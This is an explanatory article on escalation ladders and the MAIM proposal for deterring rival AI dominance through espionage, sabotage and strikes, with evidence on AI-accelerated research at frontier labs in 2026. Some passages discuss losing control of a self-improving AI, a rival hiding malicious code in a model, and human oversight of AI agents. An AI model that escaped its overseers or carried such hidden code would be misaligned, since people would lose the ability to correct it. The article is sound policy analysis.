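# Escalation ladders for state action against a rival's AI programme

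## What escalation ladders are and why they have been applied to AI

An escalation ladder is a list of hostile actions, ordered from mildest to most severe, that strategists use to plan, signal or predict a conflict. Each action, or group of similar actions, is a rung. American strategists developed the idea during the Cold War to work out how a quarrel with the Soviet Union might grow into nuclear war and where it might stop before then. Since 2025 some writers on AI policy have used it to ask what a state should do when a rival makes a bid for dominance, meaning it seeks a lead in AI large enough to put other states at its mercy. Their ladder starts with espionage and could reach physical attacks on data centres if milder steps fail.

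### Kahn's ladder

The best-known ladder comes from *On Escalation* (1965), in which the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn set out forty-four rungs, drawing on briefings he had given to military and civilian experts. The lowest rung is the "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, according to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965). The highest is "spasm war", in which a country launches everything it has to do as much damage as it can. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, list typical rungs in between, including a significant mobilisation, a worldwide embargo or blockade and, about halfway up, a local nuclear war.

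Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups separated by thresholds, which are boundaries that each side expects the other to notice. The thresholds include, in ascending order, the first use of a nuclear weapon, the first attack on a superpower's own territory and, finally, the deliberate targeting of cities.

Kahn thought the line between conventional and nuclear war was the best threshold available once fighting had begun. In a passage reproduced by the Hudson Institute, the think tank he co-founded, he argued that the line is clear, supported by both convention and emotion, low on the scale of violence, and easy for anyone to understand. He also thought it fragile, and expected two or three uses of nuclear weapons to leave it too weak to prevent more. These standards are hard to meet when drawing up a ladder for a new kind of conflict, because governments have had no time to get used to the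 lines.

In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, the political scientist James Johnson (2021) uses an earlier RAND study's definition of escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A state can therefore escalate without meaning to, by doing something that it considers minor but its rival considers significant.

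Kahn used the ladder to lay out a strategist's options and to think through how a crisis might grow or subside. He stressed that many paths lead from a small crisis to all-out war and that none is inevitable. He also warned readers not to treat any particular ladder as a theory of international relations. According to RAND, Kahn's ladder had some influence on Flexible Response, the American doctrine of meeting Soviet aggression in graded steps, although there is good evidence that policymakers never built that doctrine into their actual plans. Critics have since objected that states skip rungs and misjudge where their rivals stand.

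### Deterrence, pre-emption and prevention

A state may publish or hint at a ladder in the hope of never having to climb it. This is deterrence, which means persuading a rival against an act by worsening the result it can expect. David Abecassis gives an example of each of the two usual forms in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Deterrence by denial makes an act likely to fail, as when a state arms a threatened ally to lower an invader's chances. Deterrence by punishment threatens enough harm that an aggressor would end up worse off even if the act succeeded, as with the threat of economic sanctions against an invader.

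Strategists often regard denial as the more stable form of deterrence, and the less likely to escalate, if the threat is credible. But a threat that only makes the act slower or more expensive may not deter a rival that wants the prize badly enough, so denial may have to come close to guaranteeing failure.

A state that does not trust deterrence may consider attacking first. A pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall an enemy attack that the state believes is imminent. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, as when Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, in 1981.

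The strategist Colin Gray thought that public debate had badly confused pre-emption with prevention. *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (Gray, 2007) distinguishes them by who has chosen war. A pre-emptive attacker is responding to an enemy that has already made that choice, whereas a preventive attacker makes it itself because it fears what will happen if it waits. The more distant the danger, the more the attacker has to guess. Gray called preventive war "shooting on suspicion", but he believed that states occasionally need to do it. On these definitions, most attacks on a rival's AI programme would be preventive, because a government that is training a powerful model may have alarming plans but has not, merely by training it, decided to attack anyone.

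### How nuclear deterrence works

A nuclear arsenal deters a first strike only if enough of it would survive to hit back. In the 1950s many commentators overlooked this and supposed that war had become irrational as soon as both sides had the bomb. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) disagreed with a journalist who thought that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He estimated that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack, even if the ten stood at separate sites in shelters that could withstand almost anything short of a direct hit.

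Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force, of which surviving an attack was only one. The force must also be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, and its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate and pass on the order. Its weapons must then reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and destroy their targets despite shelters or evacuation. An enemy planning a first strike can study all six hurdles and exploit the one where the force is weakest.

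In 1941, before it had nuclear weapons, the United States kept B-17 bombers in the Philippines in the hope of deterring Japan. According to a lecture from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), the aircraft were lined up for take-off, which made them an inviting target, and Japan hit them first. Twenty years later, President Kennedy made the survival of US forces a stated aim of policy. In a budget message quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964), he said that the country had to make clear to any aggressor that enough of its forces would survive a first strike, and get through enemy defences, to inflict unacceptable losses. When two rivals both have such forces, neither can expect to gain by striking first, a situation usually called mutual assured destruction (MAD).

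### Why strategists see AI as a similar case

The argument for applying escalation ladders to AI comes chiefly from Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases this argument on two fears and a fact about hardware.

One fear is that a rival will gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could speed up every kind of military innovation. A country that had it alone might learn to track missile submarines under the sea, pinpoint mobile launchers or shoot down incoming missiles. Any of these would weaken nuclear deterrence by undermining a condition on Wohlstetter's list, either that the retaliatory force survives or that what survives can get through.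 Hendrycks and colleagues present these as possibilities, without evidence that AI will deliver any particular one. But governments can be frightened by a threat they aren't certain of. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, so these precedents are better evidence that such fears tempt people to act than that governments act on them.

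The other fear is that the rival loses control of what it builds. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They ask the reader to imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and people might be unable to follow it, let alone correct it. They consider loss of control the likely result of a recursion at full speed, though they offer no calculation to support this judgement. A state could therefore trust its rival's intentions completely and still want to stop the project, because an accident would endanger everyone.

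Competition makes the accident more likely. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a close AI race would accept a risk of 10 per cent or more rather than fall behind.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, depends on large data centres packed with specialised chips. These sites are expensive and hard to hide from satellites, and Hendrycks and colleagues hold that no one can at present defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the owner would still have to worry about hackers and disloyal staff. An AI programme spread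 over thousands of small sites would be a much poorer target. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI development may one day need less computing power and become less centralised, which could weaken this part of their argument.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues derive Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) from these premises. They propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Their ladder of "maiming attacks" on a rival's AI projects rises from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to physical strikes and wider hostilities. MAIM is partly a description, because they believe that the great powers can already disable one another's AI projects and that a state bidding for dominance should therefore expect sabotage with or without a treaty. It is also a recommendation, because they think rivals should maintain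 the standoff by making their ladders clear to one another, building large data centres far from cities and opening them to some form of inspection. They hope the resulting stalemate will delay superintelligence and give states a reason to negotiate.

The idea of threatening data centres with force predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in *TIME* magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI development and wrote that its signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wanted force to back an agreement, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect deterrence to work before any treaty exists. They doubt that states would keep such an agreement without verification and a threat behind it.

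MAIM's name recalls MAD, and both rely on vulnerability. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences so that each would stay exposed to the other's retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. But a state retaliates under MAD after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it would attack a project that has not yet harmed anyone, based on an estimate of where the project is heading. MAD also deters by threatening punishment, while most of MAIM's escalation ladder relies on denial and only the rungs near the top threaten punishment, against targets unrelated to AI.

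### Questions for judging a ladder

Any ladder meant to deter needs a trigger, the act or condition that warrants a response. A trigger becomes a red line once a state communicates it to its rival. Abecassis, drawing on work by the deterrence scholar Michael Mazarr, illustrates the parts with Taiwan. The act that the United States wants to deter is a large-scale Chinese attack on the island, the red line is the start of that attack, and the threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic harm. Some parts of this are easy, because China cannot invade without crossing the line and the whole world would see it happen. Other parts are harder, especially convincing Beijing that the United States would fight when American policy is deliberately vague about whether it would.

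In April 2025 Abecassis turned these considerations into seven conditions for successful deterrence, in order to test MAIM. He is a critic of the proposal and would prefer to see states forestall advanced AI development altogether. The conditions themselves come from general deterrence theory, though, and a supporter of MAIM could use them equally well. They concern whether a threat would hold a rival back. Whether a state would be justified in carrying it out, and what the rival would do afterwards, are separate matters. In plain words, the seven conditions ask:

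1. Is it impossible for the rival to do what the state fears without crossing the red line?
2. Can the state tell whether the rival has crossed it?
3. Can the state explain the line clearly enough for the rival to know where it is?
4. Does the rival believe that the state is able to carry out its threat?
5. Does the rival believe that the state would go through with it, given what doing so would cost the state itself?
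6. Would the threatened harm outweigh whatever the rival hopes to gain?
7. Do the rival's leaders weigh costs and benefits enough for a threat to influence them?

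## Reading a ladder and testing the order of its rungs

Abecassis's seven conditions apply to a single threat. MAIM involves a series of threats, so it also matters what the actions are and whether the two sides would agree on which are worse.

### The MAIM ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues sort the actions a state might take against a rival's AI project into five groups, from mildest to most severe:

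1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers secretly interfere with the project, so that it goes badly for reasons its owner may not understand.
3. Overt cyberattack. Hackers disrupt data centres or their power supply without disguising the attack as an accident.
4. Kinetic strike. The state damages or destroys data centres by physical force.
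5. Broader hostilities. The state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

A threshold lies between each group and the next. A state that goes from espionage to covert sabotage moves from watching to interfering. With overt cyberattacks it gives up secrecy, with a kinetic strike it begins to use physical force, and with broader hostilities it takes the conflict beyond AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic strikes would probably be unnecessary, so they do not expect every conflict to reach the top of the ladder.

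*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the ladder should be common knowledge, which means that each side knows it, knows that the other side knows it, and so on. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.) Without agreed steps, they expect "unstructured preemption", in which frightened governments may attack too early or on poor information. If both sides understood the ladder, a state could use a mild action to show that it was worried and prepared to go further. The rival might then drop its riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion. If it pressed on, it would have to divert money from research to protecting the project. If it also refused to negotiate, the other state would have much better evidence of hostile intent before it considered anything drastic.

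In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis gives two other reasons to escalate gradually. An attacker may not know whether mild measures will be enough until it tries them, and trying them may convince the rival that the attacker's threats are serious. These purposes can conflict, because sabotage meant as a warning has to be noticed, while a state that only wants the project to fail would prefer the rival to blame bad luck. When harsher action follows, the rival also has to work out whether it is being punished for something new or the attacker is trying again because its last attempt failed.

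### Other lists of measures

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) gives a longer and grimmer list. Its author, Oscar Delaney, is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. He imagines China trying to stop an American project, though he notes that the same logic applies to any pair of rivals. He ranks six measures by severity and expects China to be much less likely to use each one than the one before it.

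| Kind of action | Hendrycks and colleagues | Delaney |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Group 1 | Absent |
| Cyberattack | Group 2 if covert, group 3 if overt | Rung 1 |
| Covert physical sabotage | Group 2 | Rung 2 |
| Frequent assassination of leading AI researchers | Absent | Rung 3 |
| Conventional strikes | Group 4 | Rung 4, including strikes on the electricity grid |
| Nuclear attack | No group of its own | Rung 5 against AI sites, rung 6 to disable electronics across the country |
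| Pressure unrelated to AI | Group 5 | Outside the list |

Delaney probably leaves out espionage because he was asking which measures might set American AI back by at least six months. His most useful addition is nuclear attack. The MAIM ladder doesn't mark the line between conventional and nuclear war, Kahn's preferred threshold, which falls somewhere within its group for broader hostilities. Leaving it unmarked may be reasonable, since nuclear powers already have doctrines for that stage of a war. But a reader who sees only five groups could easily miss how much the last one covers.

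Economic pressure is hard to place on either list. Delaney puts sanctions and export controls in a footnote, with proxy wars, as actions not directly related to AI. But the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and a shortage of chips directly limits a rival's AI programme. Abecassis counts export controls as a way to hold back AI progress, and asks why states have not gone beyond them.

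A third set of measures appears in *Superpowers and AGI*, a report published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes asks what the United States and China would do if AGI were imminent or already existed. He does not predict when it will arrive.

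Stokes wants the US government to study diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures for stopping China from getting AGI first. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the news site Futurism, Joe Wilkins (2026) mocked this as a plan to bomb the competition. The report's summary makes a more modest recommendation, that the government run a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. Officials could well conclude from such an exercise that no strike would be worth the risk. Stokes also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first.

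Stokes mostly lists measures rather than ranking them, but he does compare some. Wilkins quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", whereas he regards bombing as a major threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. He is therefore ranking these measures by how he expects the victim to react, rather than by how visible or destructive they are.

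His inclusion of diplomacy also draws attention to where the MAIM ladder starts. Kahn's ladder began with a political quarrel, and around that level a government can, for example, protest, give private warnings or offer talks. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to keep talking about what each would find unacceptable, but they treat talks as a way to explain the ladder rather than as a rung on it.

In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes on rogue data centres. This is only one of the MAIM actions, and he proposed it as the penalty for breaking a moratorium, whereas under MAIM a strike comes after milder attacks have failed. According to MIRI, the idea works only if there is some level of AI progress that inspectors could detect and a strike could interrupt early enough to prevent AI that is smarter than people.

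A treaty would make the trigger clearer by putting it in writing, and it would spread responsibility for an attack across many governments. It would do less to reassure countries that never signed. Yudkowsky meant the threat to apply to those countries too, and to them an airstrike to enforce somebody else's treaty would look much like a MAIM attack by a coalition.

### Does the order hold?

The MAIM ladder ranks its groups by visibility and physical force, but neither reliably indicates how much harm an attack would do. Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be unable to trust the model with military work, even though nobody had damaged a building or admitted responsibility. An overt cyberattack that cut off a data centre's power for two days would be one group higher on the ladder but would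 probably do far less harm.

Delaney's own list has a similar difficulty. His covert sabotage could extend to blowing up a data centre, yet it stands two rungs below a missile strike that would destroy the same building. The missile strike is worse because the United States would know who fired it and would feel much more pressure to respond. He places the assassination of researchers between the two. If data centres stood in remote places, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, a missile strike on one might kill fewer people than a campaign of assassinations, and a government that ranked attacks by loss of life would then put assassination above the missile strike.

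Some evidence suggests that governments care about damage at least as much as method. Peter Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point to the first Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Stokes may well be right that a limited cyberattack would not provoke large-scale retaliation. But the MAIM ladder's third group would include both an attack that shut down a single training run and one that blacked out a region, and Washington would be unlikely to treat them alike. The attacker might not intend the greater harm. Delaney observes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may consider an attack on it more serious than the attacker meant it to be.

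Some weapons also fit more than one group. The computer worm Stuxnet was a covert cyberattack that physically destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. Abecassis considers a weapon of the same type for use against AI hardware. If the ladder ranks actions by secrecy, such a weapon would belong with covert sabotage, but it would also have crossed the line into physical destruction.

An attack's visibility also matters because Hendrycks and Khoja want the early rungs to carry a message. If other communication fails, they write, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". They also argue that MAIM does not need attribution, because sabotage sets a project back whether or not the owner knows who was behind it. Each claim is plausible, but they are hard to combine. Covert sabotage works as a warning only if the rival notices it, realises that it was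 deliberate and guesses correctly who did it and why, which becomes less likely the better the attacker hides it. A government could privately admit responsibility, but it would then give up much of the protection that secrecy provides.

Espionage is a weak signal because states do it all the time. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI development, and that military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on its data centres. An AI company that finds a foreign intruder in its network learns very little about whether a crisis has begun. It may also be unable to tell whether the intruder has crossed the first threshold, from spying to sabotage, because the access that lets a spy copy files will often let a saboteur alter them.

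Of the four thresholds, the start of physical attack comes closest to meeting Kahn's standards. It is easy to understand, and convention supports it. Delaney describes cyberattacks between states as already normal, while he and Wildeford say that launching missiles at data centres is still "beyond the pale". The other thresholds depend more on what the victim discovers, or on whether a data centre that serves banks and hospitals as well as AI researchers counts as an AI target. But Kahn also valued the nuclear threshold because it came low on the scale of violence, and the physical threshold lacks this advantage because two states could do each other a great deal of harm through hacking before either fired a missile.

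The order of the rungs may also depend on what the victim defends. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and hack a project instead of bombing it. By the same reasoning, a company that shut out every spy and hacker would be safer from the mild rungs but possibly more exposed to the severe ones. Many American officials would find advice to limit security hard to accept, partly because poor security also lets a rival steal the model.

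### Theft, distillation and the bottom of the ladder

Stealing a model usually means copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are enough to run it on other computers. The theft belongs with espionage because it is secret and damages nothing. Unlike spying that only reports on a rival's progress, though, it can change the balance of power, because a state that steals its rival's best model may wipe out the rival's lead.

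A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that stealing weights is arguably a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two states. This makes sense if the danger is that one country will dominate the others, but theft makes matters worse if the danger is that somebody will lose control of a powerful AI. Sabotage would slow the victim's project, whereas theft leaves it running at the same speed and speeds up the thief's, so two states may be close to an intelligence recursion instead of one.

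Theft can also take the place of sabotage. Delaney suggests that China may see no need to attack American projects if it is confident of copying their results quickly enough to prevent a large lead. That confidence might be mistaken, because a country with fewer chips would get less out of the same model, but while it lasted China would have a reason to stay off the higher rungs.

Distillation is even harder to classify. It means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which a company can collect by asking the stronger model a great many questions, without access to its weights. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a wide scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's director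 of science and technology policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of systematically extracting American frontier models. He also said that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

AI developers commonly use distillation, and it is not in itself illegal, so this is less clearly theft on an industrial scale than Kratsios suggested. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models, and the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* calls breaches of such terms "distillation attacks". But such a breach is normally a matter between the company and its customer, and most governments would not regard it as a hostile act by a foreign state.

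Those who take a harsher view cite the consequences. In written testimony to a US House committee, Yusuf Mahmood put China's frontier AI about seven months behind America's and said that the trade secrets, capabilities and hardware China steals directly feed its economy and military. It is uncertain how much of this is due to distillation, and if, as Kratsios said, the copies fall short of the originals, distillation can achieve only a limited amount.

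It seems better to keep the term "maiming attack" for actions that interfere with a rival's project. If it covered anything that narrows the gap, it would include distillation, but also hiring away a rival's engineers and reading its published research, and a ladder with those on it would be useless as a warning of conflict. Under the narrower definition, distillation falls below the ladder, and stealing weights belongs at the bottom of it, as espionage.

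The United States may treat distillation as a reason to retaliate. The definition of escalation Johnson uses requires only that one side consider a threshold significant, and the White House takes distillation seriously. A Chinese company might consider the same conduct ordinary engineering. If people can disagree this much about something so widely reported, the two governments would probably find it even harder to agree on how to rank acts of sabotage that neither would admit to.

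### Prediction and advice

A ladder can be a prediction that states will take certain actions or advice that they should. Hendrycks and colleagues intended MAIM as both, and Wildeford and Delaney complained that it was unclear which claim the paper was making at a given point. The comment beneath their article concedes that the paper could have been clearer. According to the comment, the descriptive claim is that states can cripple one another's AI projects and have an incentive to do so. The normative claim is that states should keep those projects vulnerable, even if technology or better security would otherwise protect them.

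Delaney later distinguished descriptive from normative MAIM more formally. Descriptive MAIM is the prediction that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because China will threaten or carry out attacks. He gives this about a one-in-four chance. Normative MAIM is the view that the safest likely path is for both countries to develop AI slowly and together, under the continued threat of sabotage, and that people who want a good outcome should try to bring this about.

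Neither claim implies that states will climb the ladder in order. Delaney thinks that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate, and it is hard to imagine any government starting with nuclear weapons. But Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Such a country would skip most of the rungs, which weakens the ladder as a prediction. It arguably strengthens the case for the ladder as advice, though, because states that would climb in order anyway would have little need of a published plan.

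There is little evidence about what states would do. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. He admits that the sample is limited, and players in a game about superintelligence have already accepted that it matters, which real governments might not. In March 2026, while at war with the United States, Iran sent drones against Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. That attack is better evidence that data centres have become military targets than that a state would start a war to stop an AI project.

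Most governments now regard training a large model as a normal, legitimate activity, and a state that attacked a training project would look like the aggressor. Wildeford and Delaney argue that this attitude would have to change before MAIM could work. Opinion could change quickly. Partly in response to Wildeford and Delaney, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect governments to become more willing to disrupt AI projects as they understand the stakes.

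Even a reliable prediction would not settle what states should do. Delaney compares three possible outcomes: sabotage leads to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races to superintelligence alone. The choice between the last two depends partly on how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe. Someone who thinks this is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some risk of war to force one, while others may think no slowdown is worth the danger because they expect a nuclear war to cause a nuclear winter. People also differ over how bad it would be for China to share control of the future, or for the United States not to.

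Two American officials could therefore both be convinced that China would climb the ladder and still give opposite advice. One might want data centres in remote places, where China could sabotage them with less loss of life and less risk of a wider war. The other might want to fortify data centres and promise severe retaliation for any attack.

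## Defining the act that triggers a response

Supporters of MAIM want states to threaten sabotage against "a bid for dominance". That phrase makes a poor trigger because it does not describe an act. It combines an aim, which a government can deny or may not yet have formed, with a gap between two countries, which can widen without the leader doing anything new, for instance because its rival has run short of chips. Dominance depends on the size of the gap. Delaney notes that no level of AI would make the United States supreme if it got there only a week before China.

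A government that wants a workable trigger therefore has to choose something more concrete that would normally come before dominance. Ideally both sides could recognise it, it would leave time to respond, and it would cover little activity that nobody has reason to fear. Five candidates compare roughly like this:

| Candidate trigger | Clarity | Warning | Harmless activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
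| A declared superintelligence project | High for a government's announcement, lower for a company's | Possibly years | Much ambitious talk |
| A capability level | Depends on the test | Uncertain | Ordinary work in software and science |
| An intelligence recursion | High in the extreme case, low on the way there | Days to years, depending on the forecast | Some safety research |
| A quantity of computing power | High, if both sides can count it | Months to years | Many commercial data centres |
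| The making of advanced chips | High | Years | Much of the computer industry |

### Announcements and capabilities

Companies have already announced projects that might qualify. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Hendrycks and Khoja say most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If announcements were enough, China could say the United States had already provoked it. But companies also announce bold plans to attract money and staff, and a company does not speak for its government. OpenAI also says rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something it should pursue.

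A rival could also avoid this trigger by running the same project under a less conspicuous name. The trigger therefore fails Abecassis's first condition, which is that the rival cannot do what the state fears without crossing the line.

A capability trigger would depend on what an AI system can do, whatever its owner calls it. Hendrycks and his co-authors list critical capabilities including highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. These make more useful thresholds than "AGI", which Hendrycks and Khoja reject because the term means too little to shape a rival's expectations.

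In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis explains why even a specific capability is hard to use as a trigger. Capabilities tend to advance together, so a model trained to be the best available programmer will probably be better at AI research too, even if no one intended it. Developers also can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding flaws in software. And a model can improve considerably after training, when developers refine it or connect it to tools that let it carry out long tasks. A company could therefore reach the trigger by accident, or months after an inspector had tested the model and found nothing wrong.

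AI laboratories looking for shared limits have run into a similar problem. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing the equivalent figures for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. But he pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

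Testing ability directly is difficult too. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests public models for skills that could speed up AI research. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these skills are also getting harder to measure. If specialists with access to a model struggle to say how capable it is, two hostile governments are unlikely to agree on whether it has passed a given level.

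### An intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and Khoja's preferred trigger is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research rather than today's AI-assisted kind. They think disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation by themselves.

This trigger is more closely connected to dominance than the others. A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article explains that if development speeds up, a small lead in time can become a large lead in capability. Suppose one country is seven months ahead, which is Mahmood's estimate of the American lead over China. If a recursion made its progress ten times faster, in those seven months it would make almost six years of progress at its earlier pace. The rival might not recover, even if it then began a recursion of its own.

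The word "fully" makes this definition hard to apply. OpenAI's stated goal is an automated researcher that works under human supervision, which would not count as a recursion on a strict reading. But supervision can mean a thousand scientists choosing every experiment or ten managers approving whatever the AI proposes. A company could move from the first to the second over several years without crossing the line, because some people would still be involved.

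The trigger would also cover safety research that many people want, so a state that sabotaged AI capable of building its own successors would stop that research along with the growth in capabilities. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could help make AI safe. According to Fortune (2026), some people hope that AI that builds its own successors will find new ways to keep AI systems in line with human intentions, but many safety experts fear that this work would fall behind the growth in capabilities.

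Analysts also disagree about how much time would be left to respond. Abecassis thinks that a state that waits until AI researchers are deployed would be reacting about as late as possible. He worries that an acceptable use of AI, such as autonomously writing software, is too close to a decisive one, such as building a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. He also notes that some people expect a recursion to move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. Nobody has observed a recursion, so a government that acted on either view would be relying on a forecast.

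A definition could avoid the word "fully" by measuring how much AI speeds up research. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes, for companies' own safety policies, that AI able to triple the pace of a laboratory's software progress should count as very dangerous. For example, the computing power needed to train a given model would halve every four months instead of every 12. A doubling of the pace, plausibly because of AI, would be an early warning sign. But if progress accelerated suddenly, there would be little time between the warning and the danger.

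### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Figures from the leading laboratories show that they are approaching recursive self-improvement gradually. Before February 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's production code. By the second quarter of 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A government that had decided to act when AI "took over the coding" would have had to pick a percentage in between, and would have struggled to explain why that one mattered more than the next.

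Writing code is only part of research. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered three broader measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). This is well short of full autonomy, but the figure depends on what Anthropic counts as leading, and another company could count differently.

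OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI also reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each human working day. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns that this does not mean research is going three times as fast, because the figure measures how long the agents run, not what they discover.

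By November, OpenAI's agents could complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but they failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to inference, the running of trained models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, also reports OpenAI's view that people remain central to AI development.

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on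 how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers. According to a summary by Globaia, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Whether these findings cross a line depends on who drew it. On Hendrycks and Khoja's definition there has been no recursion, because people still direct the research. On Forethought's numbers the answer is less clear. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times, just short of the early warning sign. But METR would not have been surprised if the overall figure were really 1.3, which is far from the warning sign, or 3, which is the danger threshold itself. (The comparison is loose,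 because METR measured performance on tasks and Forethought's thresholds concern software progress.)

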